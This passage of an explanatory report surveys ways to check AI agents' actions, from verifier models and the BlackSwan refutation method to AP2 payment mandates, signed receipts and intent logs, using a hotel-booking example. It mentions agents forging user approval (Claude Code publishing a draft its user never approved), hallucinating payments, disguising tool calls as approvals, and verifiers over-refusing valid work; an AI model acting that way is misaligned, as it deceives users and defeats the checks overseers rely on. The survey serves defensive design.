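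When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the method recovered the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems. Voting scores zero on such cases by definition. Over all cases, the gain averaged about 3 percentage points. A model that simply judged the complete answers did no better than voting in three of the four systems tested, and barely better in the fourth. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may judge better. The method can't help if every agent is wrong, as mostly happened with the frameworks in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

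### Errors that look convincing

The share of errors a confirming agent catches depends on which agent made them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 without seeing the correct solution. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

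Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a verifier can spot without solving the problem. When a strong model overlooks a case early, the rest of its argument tends to follow logically from the oversight. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, so shared training may explain part of the 17%, but it can't explain all of it, because nearly every verifier did worse on stronger models' errors.

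A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty and was barely better at judging the hardest ones. Filtering strong models' answers with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering them with the small Qwen2.5-7B, since neither helped much.

Suppose Ana's agent gets 99% of its bookings right, and a model checks them for free. If the model refuses 5% of the right bookings and each refusal costs her 20 euros, needless refusals cost 0.99 euros per booking. Wrong bookings cost 400 euros each, or 4 euros per booking on average, so under the rule for when to ask a confirmer, the check is worth using only if it catches at least a quarter of them. If it catches 17%, she is better off without it. If the agent were right 95% of the time and the check caught 68% of wrong bookings, the check would save her 13.60 euros per booking and needless refusals would cost 0.95 euros.

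The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would score differently. A mathematics problem is also harder to check than a booking when the verifier can see Ana's request. But the pattern is a reason to measure a confirmer again whenever the agent changes, because an upgrade to the agent can lower the confirmer's catch rate even if the confirmer stays the same.

### Confirmers that refuse too much

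Most verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted the large majority of correct answers, though they did worse on harder problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems 39% of their false rejections involved a mistake in their own solution. Those questions had a single right answer, and tasks that allow several good outcomes pose a different problem.

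In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write small programs that judge whether an agent has completed a task properly. They ran the programs on nearly 5,000 hidden test cases for 222 tasks. The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, and its programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones. A model that answers yes or no directly, instead of writing a program, might behave differently.

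The programs often required things the task didn't. In a banking task, one program listed the operations an agent could use but left out a harmless query that the task permitted, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. In a shop task, another program identified office items by keywords that didn't include "headphones". A program that checks Ana's booking could go wrong in the same way. If its author has the 160-euro room in mind and writes "price equals 160", the program will reject an equally good refundable room at 150.

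How much this harms Ana depends on what a refusal costs her. With the rates of GPT-6 Astra's programs and the usual Lisbon figures, the check prevents 18.92 euros of loss per booking. If a needless refusal costs her 20 euros, such refusals cost her 6.19 euros per booking on average, and the check is still worth having. If she loses the room and has to pay 100 euros more elsewhere, the average rises to 30.97 euros, and the check is no longer worth having.

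In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. Testing each program on one solution known to be valid would have exposed the fault. The agents did run tests, but some submitted their programs even though no valid solution had ever passed. In other cases the test solutions shared the program's mistaken assumption, as a solution with the price of 160 would. A better test changes something that the task leaves open, such as the price within Ana's limit, and checks that the program still accepts the solution.

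A confirmer can also refuse everything because of a technical fault. In Xu and colleagues' system for proofs, any review that ended in an error counted as a rejection, and approval had to be unanimous. Both rules are cautious, but together they made approval impossible in 10 of the 12 reviews, because the Claude verifier returned an error or no usable output. The system kept running normally, and its operators saw what looked like unanimous rejections. Xu and colleagues recommend recording "no answer" separately from "no".

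Their system also reused the text of the rejections. A component that collected proven statements for later attempts took 24 of its 93 entries from reviews of failed proofs. One of these reads like a fact about the problem, but the reviewer wrote it to show that an attempt had got its sums wrong. The same could happen in a booking system if a confirmer objected that "the cheapest room costs 120 euros" and the agent's notes kept the sentence without recording that it was an objection. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether the entries taken from reviews did any harm.

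### The cost of checking

A confirmer that works well still adds computation, and its refusals help only if the agent can do something sensible next. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, adding a verifier increased the amount of text the models processed to between 2.0 and 2.8 times the original amount, but hardly changed the overall success rate. After nearly 85% of the interventions, the agent failed to find an acceptable alternative. More attempts would have made little difference, since agents that didn't recover at once tended to repeat the same mistake.

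In one of the successful recoveries, the agent had tried to change a flight booking without checking the customer's identity. The verifier rejected the attempt and named the rule and the documents that would satisfy it. The agent then apologised, asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task.

The "tax" can disappear when it is measured per safe completion. On the airline tasks, GLM-4-9B completed about 1 of 150 conversations without breaking a rule when it worked alone, and about 8 of 150 with the general verifier. It processed 2.2 times as much text with the verifier, but less than a third as much per safe completion. That ratio is very uncertain because the counts are so small. An airline also couldn't use a system that fails or breaks a rule in about 95% of its conversations, however little text it processes per success.

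The study tested only two fairly small models, and larger ones may recover better. Sah and colleagues suggest that ordinary code should reject any identifier that didn't come from an earlier search. This check would have stopped "John Doe" without relying on a language model, but they haven't tested it.

### Looking for evidence against an action

The verifiers discussed so far mostly check whether a proposal looks right, and a wrong one may pass every such check. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list, and both are correct, but one guest had cancelled in a message that the agent never opened.

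Their method, called BlackSwan, holds back any action that would change something and takes the model through these steps:

1. It writes down what the action should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, before it looks at any new evidence.
3. It tests each suspicion against what it already knows or by looking things up, without changing anything.
4. If the evidence confirms a suspicion, it drafts a different action. Otherwise the original action goes ahead.

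The suspicion about the 120-euro room might be that its rate is non-refundable although Ana asked for a refund. The agent would open the cancellation terms, reread her request and withdraw the booking.

Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as shopping, messaging and payments. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, an unchecked agent completed 58.4% of the harder tasks. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favour of an action, reached 63.5%, and BlackSwan reached 84.7%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ACCORD, because Oh and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description and its developers reported 69.8%, but the gap is still large.

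Another experiment, run without the model's extended reasoning, separately varied two parts of the method, the question the verifier asks and whether it must write its points down before testing them.

| Question | Written down first | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking the model for objections made almost no difference by itself. It helped when the model had to commit to its objections before testing them, probably because a model that raises and tests doubts at the same time tends to pick ones it can easily dismiss.

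BlackSwan objected to the action that ends a task in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. Because it objected about seven times as often in failed tasks, an objection is fairly strong evidence of a problem. Its approval is much weaker evidence of success, since it also approved the final action in 79% of failed tasks. ACCORD objected slightly more often in successful tasks (4.1%) than in failed ones (1.8%), so its approval of the final action was no evidence of success. These rates cover only the last check, and earlier checks had already removed some errors.

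The method rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined. That many rejections would wear out a human approver within minutes, but a program only has to redraft. On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, using 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computing. The fourth model completed 77.5% of tasks without checks and 83.5% with them. The same model proposes the action, generates the suspicions and tests them, so any suspicion it doesn't generate goes untested.

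BlackSwan would probably catch the non-refundable room as long as Ana's request was still in the record. If a summary had dropped "refundable", the model might still suspect that she would want to cancel, but would find nothing to confirm or dismiss that suspicion. Under the method's rules, an unresolved suspicion doesn't block the action, so the agent would book the room. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle what an ambiguous request means, and suggest passing a recurring suspicion to the user. Since Ana can't get this payment back, it would be reasonable to ask her the first time the suspicion arises.

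## Signed authorisations and receipts

If a summary has dropped "refundable", Ana's agent can't recover the word by rechecking its own notes. The hotel could still enforce the condition if its software received a copy that Ana had signed. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text gives a different fingerprint. A *digital signature* is a code computed from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text.

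Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses both in its mandates. In *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate states what the agent may buy and a payment mandate states how it may pay. An *open* mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not found yet, while a *closed* one covers a single purchase. The hotel's code can therefore check the agent's claim to have authority, whereas Singh's public commitments left that check to an outside body.

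### When Ana approves the purchase herself

AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the order of events. Applied to Lisbon, it runs like this:

1. Ana's agent picks a room, and the hotel returns a checkout, which is a signed description of the purchase.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, a display that shows them to Ana.
3. Ana proves who she is, for example with a fingerprint, and agrees. The trusted surface signs the mandates.
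4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the *credential provider*, the company that supplies her payment details. That company checks the mandate and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel's code compares the mandate with its own checkout and starts the payment.
6. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2 expects the shopping agent to run on a language model and treats the agent as a potential attacker. It bars the trusted surface from using a language model, so a model can't create Ana's approval by writing it into the conversation. In Gareth Dwyer's case, Claude Code wrote an approval he never gave into the conversation, then published his draft.

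Both mandates contain the hash of the hotel's checkout. If the hotel raised the price from 160 to 180 euros after Ana signed, the new checkout would have a different hash and her mandate would no longer match it. For the same reason, the agent can't use her approval of one room for another.

The hotel's receipt records success or an error and contains the hash of the corresponding mandate. An agent could still hallucinate a completed payment, as one did in the evaluation by the Singaporean and Korean safety institutes, but it couldn't produce the hotel's signature. If the calendar software had required a valid receipt before adding a trip, the false booking would not have reached the calendar. In a dispute, someone with the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes to establish what the hotel offered and what the trusted surface signed. The protocol doesn't specify how to settle the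 dispute after that.

AP2 concedes that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure, because Ana sees and approves the final purchase either way. Mandates matter more when she is away.

### When Ana sets limits in advance

If Ana doesn't want to wait while the agent finds a room, the agent drafts open mandates with her limits, and she signs them on the trusted surface before leaving. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's secret key. Once the agent has found a room and received the hotel's checkout, it signs the closed mandates itself. The hotel's code then checks the closed checkout mandate against the limits in the open one, and the credential provider does the same for the payment mandates.

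AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds of limit. One lists the merchants the agent may buy from, and the other lists the items it may buy, by identification number and quantity. In its example, a buyer wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order for the blue shoes and the socks passes, but an order for both pairs of shoes fails, although both are listed. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says a budget belongs in the payment mandate. For Ana's two nights, the budget would be 400 euros.

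An open mandate should expire as soon as the task allows. The one in AP2's worked example, for a pair of trainers, lasts an hour. The agent reveals only the entries the hotel needs for its check, so the hotel doesn't learn which competitors Ana would have accepted. Hiding entries can't widen her limits, because an item or merchant counts as allowed only if the agent has revealed it.

The agent may not present an open mandate again until it receives a rejection, since otherwise it could book two hotels on one authorisation. This rule relies on the agent to comply, although AP2 regards the agent as a potential attacker. If the agent broke the rule, each hotel would see a valid mandate but not the other booking, so a company that sees both payments, such as the credential provider, would probably have to detect the second one.

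The hotel or the credential provider can also return the decision to Ana by sending an error called "unresolved_constraint". Suppose she has signed a limit that requires a refund up to noon on the day before arrival, and the hotel's code can't evaluate it. The hotel can send the error rather than guess, and Ana then approves or refuses the final purchase herself. The error can't help if nobody wrote a refund condition into the mandate, because there is no condition to evaluate.

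### Why ordinary code does the checking

AP2 requires all validation to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses language models for everything else. The hotel's agent may discuss rooms with Ana's agent in ordinary sentences, but deterministic code checks whether the mandate allows the purchase. This code always gives the same answer to the same input. It can't be persuaded to make an exception, and it checks the fiftieth request as strictly as the first.

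If such a program works correctly, it catches every booking that breaks a written limit and no others. Its catch rate is therefore the share of wrong bookings that break a written limit. Suppose 500 bookings are wrong. If 300 of them exceed the budget or use a hotel that isn't on the list, and the other 200 violate only conditions that nobody wrote down, the catch rate is 60%. Raising it would take a more complete mandate, because the program already catches every booking that breaks a written limit.

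Two deterministic programs can also disagree. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a test of a different protocol in which two separately written checkers disagreed on 5 of 879 messages because they handled the number 1e400 differently. Some software treats it as infinity and some reports an error. An attacker could look for the more lenient checker. A standard for mandates therefore has to specify how to read each number and address, as well as which comparison to make.

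### Authorised but not wanted

The agent drafts the mandates after determining what task the user wants done, and AP2 treats how it determines this as out of scope. In the Lisbon example, the mistake happens at this stage. Suppose the agent's draft contains the dates, the budget and a list of hotels, but nothing about refunds. If Ana signs it, the non-refundable room at 120 euros passes every check. The signatures are genuine, the hashes match, and the total of 240 euros is within her budget, so the records would support the hotel in a dispute.

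Ana could notice the omission when she signs, but the trusted surface shows her the agent's draft, and a missing condition is easy to overlook. Suppose 5% of drafts leave out a condition and she notices as often as Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. About 4.3% of the mandates she signs would then lack a condition, and the hotel's code would apply them as written.

Remembering the word isn't enough either, because neither of the two limits in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* tests cancellation terms. The example checkout has a field for the return policy ("30-day returns"), but no limit refers to it. Ana would be safe if the hotel sold the refundable rate under a separate item number and her mandate listed only that number, though her agent would have to look up the number before she signed. AP2 also allows new kinds of limit if their designers specify the data format and the method of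 checking. Someone could therefore define a "refundable" limit, which would work at hotels whose software supports it.

Each item in an open mandate has a title and a number, but the code compares only the number. If the agent paired the non-refundable room's number with the title "Refundable double", Ana would read the title while the hotel checked the number. This error is less likely when she approves the final purchase, because the description then comes from the hotel's signed checkout.

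In one version of the protocol, the agent's provider signs in Ana's place, using its own key, and the hotel relies on the provider's assurance that she agreed. AP2 also lets one company fill several roles, so the provider could run the trusted surface as well. That assurance may satisfy a hotel that knows and trusts the provider, but it is much weaker evidence if Ana says the provider misled her.

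On its home page, AP2 describes its principle as "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" and presents signed proof of the user's intent as a direct answer to agent error and hallucination. This is fair for an error that breaks a signed limit, but if the error is in the draft, the user signs the error too. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key authorised a text, not that Ana understood it or wanted what it permits. Requiring the trusted surface to ask about refunds would protect her better than a stronger signature, because it would not depend on the agent to raise the subject.

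### Records of authority, action and stated intent

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also records what a user has authorised. Proof-Carrying Messages and tool receipts mainly record what an agent has done, while the Intent Declaration Primitive records what an agent says it is about to do.

| Design | What a valid record shows | Who can check it | Whom they must trust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
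| AP2 | A purchase fits the signed limits | The hotel and the payment companies | The trusted surface and the holder of the signing key | Specification, and a simulation by another developer |
| Verifiable Intent | An identified cardholder authorised the purchase | The hotel, card network and card issuer | The issuer that vouches for the cardholder's key | Company claims, and the same simulation |
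| Proof-Carrying Messages | A separate service recorded an action or approval | Any receiver with that service's public key | The recording service and the programs that run the tools | The developer's own tests |
| Tool receipts | A tool ran and returned a certain result | Whoever holds the secret key | The program around the model, and the tool | The developer's own tests on synthetic cases |
| Intent Declaration Primitive | The agent stated a goal before it acted | People with access to the log | The component that keeps the log | Design only |

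Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, announced it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* and described a single record that links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase. According to Kaushik, AP2 defines how companies express and communicate what an agent may do, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The user's key is often tied to authentication on her own device, which can give the hotel better evidence than the agent provider's assurance.

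Fourez asks how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". A record of authorisation can't fully show this, because what Ana asked for may differ from the text she signed. The announcement contains endorsements from eight companies, including Google, but no test results.

### Evidence from outside the agent

A mandate is little help when an agent reports something that has happened, such as "I opened the cancellation terms" or "Ana approved this rate". Signing the message doesn't help much either, since an agent can also sign a false statement. Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages therefore require evidence that the agent can't write. A separate service decides whether each tool call may go ahead and records it in a log. When the agent later makes a claim, it attaches the relevant records, and the receiver rates the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A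 claim that rests only on the agent's own report can't be rated as proven.

The agent can show the receiver that a record is in the log without sending the whole log. The service hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats this until one hash remains, which it signs. The agent supplies only the hashes needed to recompute the signed hash from the record. For a log of n records, this takes at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so 20 are enough for a million records.

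Linking a record to the right claim proved harder than signing it. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so an agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and present this as approval of a refund. An early draft of the protocol accepted this as proof. The current version requires linked records of the approval, the request it answered and the action in question. Tests then showed that a receiver could still accept approval of a 5-dollar refund as approval of a 50-dollar request. A receiver can now require proof that the approval covers the current request.

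The protocol also controls how authority passes from one agent to another, which AP2 leaves outside its specification. A person approves a grant with certain conditions, and an agent that delegates the task may only narrow it. If Sat(C) is the set of requests that meet the conditions C, the delegated conditions C′ must satisfy

Sat(C′) ⊆ Sat(C)

If Ana approves a grant for refundable rooms up to 200 euros, her agent could delegate one for refundable rooms up to 150 euros. It couldn't delegate one that omits "refundable", because the protocol counts a missing condition as widening the grant, which it doesn't allow. This would prevent the kind of loss that Sun and colleagues measured in handoff notes, provided the condition was in the grant Ana approved.

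Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of the 712 messages that were lies, the protocol rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10 (1.4%). All ten relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited software tests that had passed, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. A hotel booking could fail the same way if an agent proved that a refundable room was free at noon but another guest took it at one. Receivers can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence.

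Ghosh set four targets before the first run, and the protocol missed two. It was supposed to accept no lies, but it accepted at least one. It was also supposed to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence, but it proved 76 of 78 (97.4%). It met the other two targets. No claim that rested on the agent's word alone counted as proven, and after a correction, the two checkers agreed on every message.

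These are good results, but Ghosh designed the protocol, the checkers and the lies, and revised the protocol after it accepted 23 of 687 lies in a first run. The recording service also ran in the same process as the programs it recorded, so the tests provide little evidence about whether an attacker could break into the service. Anyone who obtained its key could forge messages, grants and log records.

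Ghosh also simulated AP2 and Verifiable Intent from their specifications, without running their software. The simulated AP2 accepted 504 of the 712 lies, and the simulated Verifiable Intent accepted 509. However, 450 of the lies concerned tests, websites and files, which mandates don't cover. The other 262 concerned approvals and grants, and the simulated AP2 caught 208 of them. It rejected some of these only because the test messages lacked information it needed. Ghosh's best estimate of a fairer count implies that it caught about 159, or 61% of the 262. Few of these lies resembled a hotel booking, so this figure doesn't show how often AP2 would catch lies about purchases.

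### Receipts for tool calls

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a simpler system, NabaOS, for checking an agent's reports to its own user. The program around the language model runs each tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and selected facts. It authenticates the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have. Another component compares the model's answer with the receipts. If Ana's agent wrote that it had checked the cancellation terms, but no receipt showed that it had opened them, the system would flag the claim.

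In this system, the same secret key creates and checks a receipt. The hotel would need the key to check one, and could then forge others, so the receipts are useful to Ana or her agent's provider but not to strangers. Checking a receipt also doesn't reveal whether a tool returned false data.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 synthetic answers with an inserted error and 600 without one:

| Inserted error | Share detected |
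|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system also flagged 4% of the correct answers. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Basu also says that changing the number of results would invalidate a receipt, but the formula for authenticating receipts doesn't include that number. To detect such a change, a checker would have to recount the results from the tool's original output.

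If only 5% of answers contained an error, nearly half of the system's alerts would be false alarms, even at a detection rate of 91%. Real errors may also be subtler than inserted ones, as Basu acknowledges. Detecting an inference presented as a fact depends partly on the model labelling its own inferences honestly.

### Declaring a goal before each step

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that agents state their goal before every action. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has not been adopted as a standard, and the current version expires on 10 December 2026.

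Before each action, the agent would send a controlling component a declaration stating its goal, the basis for its reasoning, its confidence between 0 and 1, and whether a human should decide. The component would reject any request without a declaration and store the declarations it receives in a log that reveals later changes. If the agent declared that a human should decide, the action would have to wait for that decision, even if the rules permitted it. After each action, the component would compare it with the declaration and alert a person to any mismatch.

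The log would prevent an agent from inventing a convenient goal afterwards. Sato also presents it as a record of what the agent was thinking, but the experiments on self-reports give little reason to accept that. The draft itself includes a warning that nobody independently verifies the confidence level.

If Ana's agent declared "book the cheapest room" and then booked it, the declaration would match the action, and the log would accurately record the wrong goal. If it declared a refundable room and booked the non-refundable one, the component might detect the mismatch, but ordinary code can't reliably compare a free-text goal with a room's cancellation terms. The comparison also comes after the action, when Ana has already paid for a room she can't cancel.
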